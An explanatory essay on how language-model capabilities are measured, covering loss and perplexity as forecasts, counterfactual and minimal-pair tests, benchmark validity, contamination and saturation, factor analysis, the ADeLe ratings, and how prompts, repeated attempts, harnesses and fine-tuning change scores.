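In late 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70.

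This forecast gives a level of loss but doesn't name the abilities that will appear there. People learned that 0.76 was connected to mathematics only after a model at that level had produced the results, and nobody could have derived the connection from how well the model predicted a sample of code. The levels also apply only to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz says that different training data and different ways of cutting text into tokens produce different scores, which makes companies hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord, he adds, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample was small.

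It is easier to check whether the loss has tracked ability over time, because the loss can now be compared with indexes of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one. The method gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, on the same scale, and chooses the numbers that best fit all the known scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared if other models were tested on both. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, works this way.

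Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length. The loss of OpenAI's models changed little in those years, so forecasts of ability based on loss would have missed the acceleration.

In February 2026 the fall in OpenAI's loss sped up by a factor of between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. Yet neither Epoch AI's capability index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching change, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation in December. The loss measures how well a model predicts one token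 at a time, while the tests behind the indexes let it write as many tokens as it needs. Models may differ in how well they use those extra tokens, and that skill can improve while the loss stays almost the same. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

The jump in OpenAI's loss may also have an ordinary cause. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its first stage of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is gw's default explanation, offered without claiming certainty. If it is right, part of the steep trend comes from the company catching up, and extending the trend into 2027 would exaggerate future progress.

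Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and helped plan the paper by Ganguli and colleagues, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He calls the loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to using it as a limit. According to Techkoll, he reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability on Epoch AI's index while hardly changing the loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and the two companies measured it on different text. As Lorica notes, a limit on the first stage of training would also give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. The loss would then be an even poorer guide to what their models can do.

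Even without any later training, a model with a lower loss does not always give more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that when one model is more confident than another, it has to be sufficiently more accurate as well to get the lower perplexity. Suppose that two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.60 and is right 70% of the time. The second always gives its preferred answer 0.99 and is right 80% of the time. Their losses are

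first model: −(0.7 × ln 0.60 + 0.3 × ln 0.40) = 0.63

second model: −(0.8 × ln 0.99 + 0.2 × ln 0.01) = 0.93

The second model gives more correct answers but has the higher loss, because confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. Choosing the first model for its lower loss may be reasonable for someone who wants well-judged probabilities, but it is the wrong choice for someone who only needs a yes or a no.

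OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures therefore support using the loss to measure progress in the first stage of training, but only within one company's series of models. A large drop in the loss is a reason to test the new model more carefully, though it does not show what to test for.

Forecasts of particular abilities do not supply that list either. Fitting an S-shaped curve requires a test of the task, and fine-tuning a small model requires examples of it. An index built from many benchmarks covers more tasks, but people chose every one of those benchmarks. The models' accuracy at predicting crimes rose with their size, so a forecaster might well have extended that curve to a larger model, but only after Ganguli and colleagues had thought of asking a language model about defendants.

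## Tests designed by people: controlled evaluations and benchmarks

Some test designers isolate one ability with a small set of closely matched questions. Others collect hundreds of different tasks to find out how far a model's abilities extend.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a controlled evaluation, an expert picks one ability and writes prompts that are alike in everything except what that ability requires. To test grammar, for example, the expert can compare the probabilities that a model gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The correct word is "are", because the subject is "keys". The two sentences, which linguists call a minimal pair, share every other word, so it hardly matters how much the model has read about cabinets.

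Testers can use "The keys to the cabinet" to detect a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, since it would choose "is" instead of "are". A model that simply prefers "are" would pass, so the tester also needs "The key to the cabinets", where "is" is correct. In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested LSTMs on this kind of agreement, using sentences from Wikipedia. Networks trained specifically to choose between singular and plural verbs made errors less than 1% of the time overall, but did worse when a noun of the other number came between the subject and the verb. Networks trained only to predict the next word made far more errors on those sentences. Most sentences contain no such noun, so an overall score would have hidden the weakness.

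In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues applied the same idea to whole tasks. They took 11 tasks that models did well and created "counterfactual" versions, changing one convention in each but keeping the method of solving it the same. For the addition task, they changed the number base. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. Someone who understands carrying can work out that 37 + 48 is 85 in base 10 and 86 in base 9, where 7 + 8 makes one nine with six left over.

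A model could also fail simply by ignoring the instruction about the base. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked which number comes next after a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 has not taken in the instruction. These were the results in percent, from 1,000 two-digit additions and 200 next-number questions per base:

| Model and question | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
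|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, addition step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4, next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5, addition | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| Claude 1.3, addition | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| PaLM 2, addition | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |

All four models were almost perfect in base 10, so an ordinary test would have found little difference between them. In base 9, GPT-4 usually gave the correct next number but got most of the sums wrong. Claude's score of 0.2% on the sums is harder to interpret, because Claude answered only 47.5% of the next-number questions correctly.

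The models generally did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10. Familiarity with a base therefore seems to matter more than its closeness to base 10. The clocks that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J could produce this pattern, since a clock with ten positions gives the wrong last digit in base 9.

The low scores do not prove that GPT-4 had only memorised base 10. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, its base 9 score with step-by-step reasoning rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 may be inherently harder because it has an extra digit, and that people might also do worse in an unfamiliar base when rushed. On most tasks, the models that did better under normal conditions also did better under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that models combine general methods with habits that work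 only in the usual case, and that traditional tests remain useful.

In one programming test, models had to write in ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it counts list items from one instead of zero. GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval with a single attempt fell from 87.4% to 68.2%. On the 53 problems where a normal Python solution would fail under the new rule, it fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. The overall result understates the weakness because many of the problems do not depend on how the language counts.

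All four models date from 2023, so these scores don't show how well current models add in base 9. The design works with any model, but it gives detailed results for only one ability at a time. An expert also has to choose the ability and find a way to change the task without making it much harder or easier.

### Collecting tasks by the hundred

BIG-bench, a benchmark released in 2022, was designed for breadth. Its 204 tasks range from linguistics and physics to finding a checkmate and guessing a film from emojis. Anyone could submit a task through GitHub, and the organisers reviewed submissions in public. About 450 people from 132 institutions contributed.

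Larger models did better on average but still fell well short of human experts. The differences between tasks, which nobody could have found with a handful of tests, were more informative than the average. Scores on tasks that mainly required knowledge tended to rise steadily with model size, while scores on tasks with several steps or all-or-nothing marking often stayed low and then jumped. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that size was closely related to performance on some BIG-bench tasks and unrelated to it on others.

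An open invitation brings in tasks that no single team would think of. But people submit what interests them, so the 204 tasks are not a random sample of everything a model might do. With more accountants and fewer linguists among the contributors, the same models would have had different average scores.

Some later collections are meant to be difficult. Humanity's Last Exam, organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI and published in *Nature* in January 2026, contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The organisers accepted a question only if leading models at the time got it wrong, so low scores were certain when the exam came out and did not show how models would do on expert questions in general. Later scores do show how many questions newer models can answer that the earlier ones got wrong.

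Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, argue that benchmarks measure performance but rarely help researchers discover behaviour, and they doubt that more benchmarks would explain what models do. They imagine a new kind of model, the Newformer, that beats every transformer on most benchmarks but is too expensive for anyone to train again. Researchers could tell from the scores that it is better, but not what it does differently. If it did well on one test and badly on a related one, they would know where to look, but they would still have to read its output to find out why.

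A behaviour here is a rule that predicts some aspect of a model's output from its input, such as whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. Copying is one example. Researchers first noticed from transformers' output, rather than from a score, that the models reused unfamiliar names from earlier in a text. They then found the attention heads that do this, and later found related heads that appear to be responsible for in-context learning.

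The history of GPT-3 supports their argument. Users discovered in July 2020 that it could write web pages, and OpenAI published HumanEval, a coding benchmark, a year later. But a contributor who submits a strange task on a hunch may be the first to learn that a model can do it. The discovery then comes from the hunch, and running the same test on later models only measures an ability people already know to look for.

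### Does a reasoning test measure reasoning?

Even a test for a known ability may measure something else. Psychologists call a test construct-valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Mathematical reasoning can't be observed directly either. One well-known benchmark measures it indirectly, by giving a point for each primary-school word problem where the final number is exactly right.

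Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark designers deal with this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. They found that:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested;
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks;
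- 53.4% offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure;
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately well, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

Many designers also use whatever questions are easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark made from AIME problems therefore does not test how well a model handles awkward numbers, although its results usually appear under the heading of mathematics.

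The lack of statistics matters most for short tests. A year's two AIME papers contain 30 problems. If a model solves 80% of them, and the problems are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30) = 0.073

or about 7 percentage points. Another model that scores 87% may be no better. A longer test reduces this error, but it does nothing about the missing awkward numbers.

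### Answers seen in training

Contamination makes a score too high in a way that is hard to measure from outside. Suppose that a model can solve 60% of the questions in a benchmark and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. Its score will be

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

or 68%. Anyone who knew that the fraction was a fifth could correct the score, but people outside the company can seldom search the training data as OpenAI did for GPT-3's sums.

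*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, greatly altered scores. Memorising some of the questions would make a model's scores change in this way, but a model may also be sensitive to wording for other reasons. Companies can also raise a score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result, a practice that has distorted at least one popular ranking.

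Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks used human exams or other existing material, which is more likely to be in the training data. New questions are safer until they are published. The organisers of BIG-bench put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers could filter those files out of training data, which works if developers cooperate. Counterfactual tasks offer some protection even without this cooperation, because memorising a sum in base 10 does not help a model do it in base 9.

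### When every model gets full marks

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer distinguish between strong models, as has happened with MMLU. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Researchers usually respond by writing a harder test, but stronger models may appear before experts have finished writing and checking the questions.

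In a paper published in October 2026, researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested whether old questions can still be useful. Two models may both answer a question correctly but reach the answer in very different ways, and a transcript records how each one did it.

The researchers recreated saturation with existing models. For each half-year, they used models from the previous half-year as a reference group. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest models in that group all answered it correctly. The researchers then tried to predict how well newer models would do on the remaining, harder questions, using only transcripts of those models answering saturated questions correctly. Because every transcript showed a correct answer, the predictions had to rely on how the models worked through the questions.

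Comparing transcripts in pairs worked best. Another language model read two transcripts at a time and judged which showed more capability. The researchers then used the reference models to convert these judgements into predictions. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only scores. In coding, the error was 0.14, compared with 2.14 for the baseline. Judging transcripts one at a time, or measuring features such as their length, was not reliably better than the baseline.

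However, the baseline is easy to beat. It assigns every new model the average ability of the older ones, but new models are usually stronger, so extending the trend would probably beat it too. The method is also much less accurate without the model's reasoning, which companies often hide. In coding, removing the reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62. Even so, the comparisons beat the baseline for six commercial models with hidden reasoning, including Claude Fable 5.

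The method failed badly in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. Models had changed the most at that point, so testers would have needed the method most. Comparisons calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On the simplest version of such a scale, if one model solves a question half the time, a model 2.5 units weaker solves it 8% of the time. Deleting the reasoning from the transcripts removed only about half of the squared error.

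### One general ability or several?

People usually want to know how a model will do on their own tasks, which are not in any benchmark. Psychologists have a similar aim when they use a few tests to estimate how well someone will do at school or at work. They often rely on factor analysis, which explains many scores by a few hidden abilities, called factors. With two factors, a model's score on a task is

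score = (a × factor 1) + (b × factor 2) + error

where each model has its own two factor values and each task has its own a and b, called loadings. A task with a high a and a b near zero depends almost entirely on the first factor. The method works out all of these numbers from a table of scores, and researchers then look at the loadings and decide what to call each factor.

Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variation in scores. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on reasoning but worse on language modelling. The data were sparse for so many tasks, and the factors fitted them rather poorly by standard measures.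 Some groupings are also odd. For example, a test of social bias was among the tasks most strongly associated with the reasoning factor.

An analysis of more models found one factor instead of three. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that this factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, which means the factor accounted for at least about 58% (0.76²) of the variation in scores on each one.

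This could mean that language models have a general ability, like the general intelligence psychologists measure in people. Kearns suggests that such a factor mostly reflects model size. Among children aged 4 to 14, vocabulary, height and running speed all rise together, but nobody would infer that a single ability explains all three. Larger models may likewise be better at most tasks for separate reasons.

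Kearns therefore proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, and these in turn influence its scores, with some measurement error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, the statistical model no longer had one dominant factor. It also predicted scores on benchmarks that were not used to fit it, and did so more accurately than an approach based on scaling laws. This is good evidence that a single factor can be misleading, though it comes from one collection of results.

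Factor analysis has a more basic problem with new tasks: a task has no loadings until many models have tried it. In the supplement to their *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) note that Burnell's factors allow only a rough guess about a new task, based on which abilities it seems to need. They looked for a way to make that guess precise.

### Rating what each question demands

Their method, called ADeLe, describes questions and models on the same scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) set it out in the preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*:

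1. They wrote instructions for rating any question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands. Eleven are abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A further rating records how hard the answer is to guess.
2. GPT-4o applied these instructions to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that five people had agreed on.
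3. The researchers gave the questions to 15 models. To measure one ability, they used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher. They defined a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, this was 4.3 for natural science.
4. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict from a question's 19 ratings whether the model would answer it correctly.

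If a model is rated 2 for logical reasoning ability and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, and the ratings suggest that it would fail because it can't reason well enough. Adding hard questions to the test would lower the model's average score but should barely change its ability rating.

Researchers can also use the ratings to check what existing benchmarks measure. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable use of most of the other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the work, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second demands more. Much of the disagreement about whether language models can reason may come from comparing such tests.

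Zhou and colleagues measured the predictions by taking one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, and checking how often the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would achieve 0.50 on this measure, which statisticians call AUROC, and perfect predictions would achieve 1. They compared their program with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question, and with a program that used only the average meaning of its words:

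| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned model | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

ADeLe predicted success no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but its predictions held up better on unfamiliar ones. Its estimates of how often a model would succeed were off by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. In the preprint, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's summary reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but the preprint's 0.88 is for familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of correct predictions.

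Predictions for the reasoning models lost the most accuracy. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think the main causes were that their questions missed some combinations of demands and that too few were hard enough for the best models. They expect that harder and more varied questions would make predictions for new benchmarks nearly as accurate as those for familiar tasks. The shortage of hard questions matters more for today's models, which are much stronger than o1.

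The "new" benchmarks were also fairly similar to the others. All 20 used written questions, and few involved social understanding or acting on changing circumstances. Spending a day repairing a large program, as an agent might, is a less familiar kind of task than any of these, and the ratings would need new scales to cover it.

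## How much the result depends on how the model is asked

Most benchmark scores come from asking a model each question in one way. The same model can score much higher or lower if testers reword the prompt, allow several attempts, let it keep its earlier reasoning or train it a little further. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Elicitation matters most when a model fails, because a bad prompt and a missing ability can produce the same low score.

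### Reordering four film reviews

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from GPT-3. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) asked a version with 2.7 billion parameters whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each prompt contained four reviews with the right answers, followed by a new one. The model's accuracy on the new reviews ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%, depending on the order of the four examples. A tester who used only the worst order would have concluded that the model could do little better than guess.

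The model favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and words that were common in its training text. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

Zhao and colleagues measured this bias by replacing the new review with "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative. For one prompt, the model still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction divides each probability by the one for "N/A" and picks the larger result. Suppose that a review gets 0.58 for positive and 0.42 for negative. Then

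positive: 0.58 ÷ 0.618 = 0.94

negative: 0.42 ÷ 0.382 = 1.10

and the answer changes to negative. Corrections of this kind raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on some tasks. With another prompt, the model would have been right 94% of the time if the researchers had required a probability of 68% instead of 50% before counting an answer as positive. The model's probabilities already separated good reviews from bad ones, but the usual way of reading them lost much of that information.

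Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably make accuracy stable. It still varied a lot with 16 examples, and sometimes with larger versions of GPT-3 too. One example had made GPT-3 almost perfect at two-digit addition, but when the task was to sort texts into 14 topics, one example lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated that example's answer.

### "Let's think step by step"

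A year later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that one sentence, "Let's think step by step", helped with many different tasks. They put it after each question and let the model write out its reasoning, then fed this text back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. Writing out the steps helps a model solve problems that it can't solve by answering at once.

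They mostly tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. For comparison, they also asked for direct answers, using two different phrases to introduce the answer. One named the expected format, such as a number, and the other was simply "The answer is". These were some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Direct, format named | Direct, "The answer is" | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
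| MultiArith: word problems with several steps | 17.7 | 22.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K: harder school word problems | 10.4 | 12.5 | 40.7 |
| AddSub: easier word problems | 72.2 | 77.0 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA: everyday knowledge | 68.8 | 72.6 | 64.6 |
| StrategyQA: yes-or-no questions | 12.7 | 54.3 | 54.8 |
| Coin Flip: is the coin still heads up? | 12.8 | 53.8 | 91.4 |

The sentence helped most with problems that take several steps and did not help with the easier sums or everyday knowledge. On the yes-or-no questions, the score rose 42 points with the sentence, but it rose almost as much when only the answer phrase was changed. The starting score of 12.7% is far below what guessing would get, so the model was probably failing to give a usable yes or no. The gain on multi-step arithmetic is much more convincing, because without the sentence the score stayed below 23% with either answer phrase.

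Similarly worded prompts got different scores. According to *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), "Let's think" scored 57.5% on MultiArith. A program that searched for better prompts found a longer sentence, which asked for the steps "to be sure we have the right answer" and scored 82.0%. Kojima and colleagues got 93.0% by putting eight problems with written-out solutions in the prompt. Anyone who had tried only the weaker prompts would have underestimated the model.

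### How much wording still matters

Those results are now out of date, because developers have since trained models to reason at length without being asked. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) found that models from December 2023 still did better with special instructions and examples. Newer ones, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed much less when told to reason step by step. Even without that instruction, the models from 2024 already wrote about a hundred times as much text as the older ones.

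Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that the prompt's wording hardly affected the best models' scores. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with three prompts: a bare question, detailed instructions to reason like an expert instructor, and an order to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively. Switching off the reasoning that models do before answering had a larger effect. It lowered GPT-5's score to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%.

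A model that is already right 98% of the time has little room to improve, but Ku's results for weaker models are also a reason for some caution about prompt effects. One model with 8 billion parameters scored between 53.2% and 70.1% on a 77-question exam, depending on the prompt. On the 1,037 questions, it scored between 61.7% and 63.2% with the same three prompts, so most of the difference on the exam was probably noise. A model's total score can also stay about the same while many of its answers change. When Ku shuffled the answer options, a model with 7 billion parameters lost 150 right answers and gained 158 others.

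In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited the questions in existing benchmarks without changing the right answers, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks. For each group of similar edits, they took the one that lowered a model's score most, and they averaged these drops over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Edits to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3 points. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points.

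These drops are larger than a typical user would see, because they come from the worst edit in each group. GPT-5 was also running with minimal reasoning, which helps explain why Ku found it much steadier. But reasoning does not remove the effect. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude reason before answering, the average loss from three of the most damaging kinds of edit fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

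A single edit also changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how far the models moved, and two nearly tied models can swap places over a handful of questions. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from Nvidia, gives a better idea of the size of the differences. It averaged eight runs for each of several prompts and found that the standard deviation between prompts ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points across three open models and four benchmarks. At the top of that range, scores from two randomly chosen prompts would differ by about two points on average, enough to reverse many published comparisons.

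Some prompts put one group of models at a disadvantage. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, small models beat large ones by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Hakim suspected that the large models were making mistakes because they wrote longer answers.

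To check this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models and asked for brief answers, for instance under 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%, so the gap shrank by two-thirds. With brief answers, the large models overtook the small ones on two of the five benchmarks, one in school mathematics and one in science, but fell slightly further behind on a reading test.

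The two reversals rest on only 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems. Hakim had also selected all 115 problems because the large models did badly on them. A model that misses a problem by bad luck with one prompt may well get it right with any other, so some of the improvement may not come from brevity. A better test would also have asked for short answers to problems on which the large models had done well. Still, a gain of 26 points is large, and it came from asking for less text, whereas GPT-3 had gained from being asked for more. The best prompt depends on the model and the task, so using the same prompt for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison.

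### One success in many attempts

Even with a fixed prompt, a model can give a different answer each time. Chen and colleagues used this variation when they tested Codex, OpenAI's programming model. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the k programs the model writes for it passes the tests.

To estimate it, they generated n = 200 programs per problem and counted the c programs that passed. Suppose that somebody draws k of the n programs at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. A draw contains no correct program only if all k come from the n − c wrong ones, which can happen in C(n − c, k) ways. Therefore

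pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 2 of the 200 programs are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 198/200, or 1%. A draw of 100 programs misses both correct ones only if both are among the 100 left behind. The chance of that is

100/200 × 99/199 = 0.249

so pass@100 is about 75%. The same model on the same problem can be reported as succeeding 1% or 75% of the time.

A simpler method would treat the observed 1% as the true success rate and calculate 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. If the true rate were 1%, the right answer would be 63%, but the simpler method would give only about 55% on average over many repeats of the experiment. This is because observed rates that are too low reduce the result by more than rates that are too high raise it. The formula with C(n, k) gives the right average, although its result for a single problem is still uncertain. With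 one correct program instead of two, pass@100 would be 50%, and with three it would be 88%.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. Testers also need to choose a suitable temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because more varied programs give more chances of finding a correct one.

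Whether one success in 100 attempts counts as a capability depends partly on whether anyone can identify the successful attempt, which is hard without tests. A more specialised version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the tests to pick the best of 100 programs. When they instead picked the program with the highest average log-probability per token, the score was 44.5%, so only about a sixth of the gain from extra attempts remained.

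Allowing many attempts also makes a lucky success more likely. On a multiple-choice question with four options, someone who guesses ten times has a 94% chance of being right at least once, so pass@10 would be almost useless as a measure of knowledge. Random typing would practically never produce a working Python function, so Codex's 70.2% is good evidence of some programming ability. But faulty tests can inflate that score. If each wrong program had a 0.5% chance of passing the tests, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of 100 wrong programs passed.

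Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer, which requires no tests. This raised the score of Google's older model PaLM on MultiArith from 66.1% to 89.0%, according to Kojima and colleagues. The best current models gain much less from it on tests where they already answer nearly every question correctly. When Ku took the most common of five answers from GPT-5 to each of the 1,037 LSAT questions, 18 wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong. On most of the questions that the leading models still missed, they chose the same wrong option all five times, so repeating the question would not have helped. This does not show whether a different prompt or better tools would have.

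### The same model with a better memory

For tasks that take many steps, the software around the model can matter more than the wording of the prompt. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A program called a harness shows the model the state of the game, carries out the model's moves, and determines what information the model has from earlier moves.

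OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on the benchmark's games, even though it had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Its scores tripled when OpenAI ran it with a harness that kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories to fit in its context window. With this harness, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

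A company has an obvious interest in finding a set-up that makes its model look better, so it helps that the benchmark's organisers repeated the comparison with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning. The scores, in percent, were:

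| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the standard harness, the score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned, and strangely the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none. With the adapter, it solved almost everything at every reasoning setting. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run, so the higher score did not come from spending more money.

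The gap is smaller for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). With the adapter it scored 100%, a result that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports.

The adapter gives the model no information about the games' rules, so it is hard to argue that the adapter solves the games for the model. Human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. If they forgot everything except a few written notes after each move, they would probably do much worse, and nobody would take that as the limit of their ability. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the standard harness: it treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize also thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to cope with those conditions. In another experiment,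 GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs, such as a maze solver. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the people in its tests had no such help.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

When a model succeeds at a task only after fine-tuning, it may simply have learned the task from the training examples.

One way to examine this objection is to limit how much the training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Elizabeth Donoway and others trained only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters and measured how much of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. For example, if the original scored 30% and the fully fine-tuned model 80%, a score of 55% would close half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of it, and training thousands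 to tens of thousands closed 95%.

If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. That seems too little to contain a general method for solving science questions, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The argument is weaker for 10,000 parameters, which hold 20 kilobytes, enough for a short textbook chapter.

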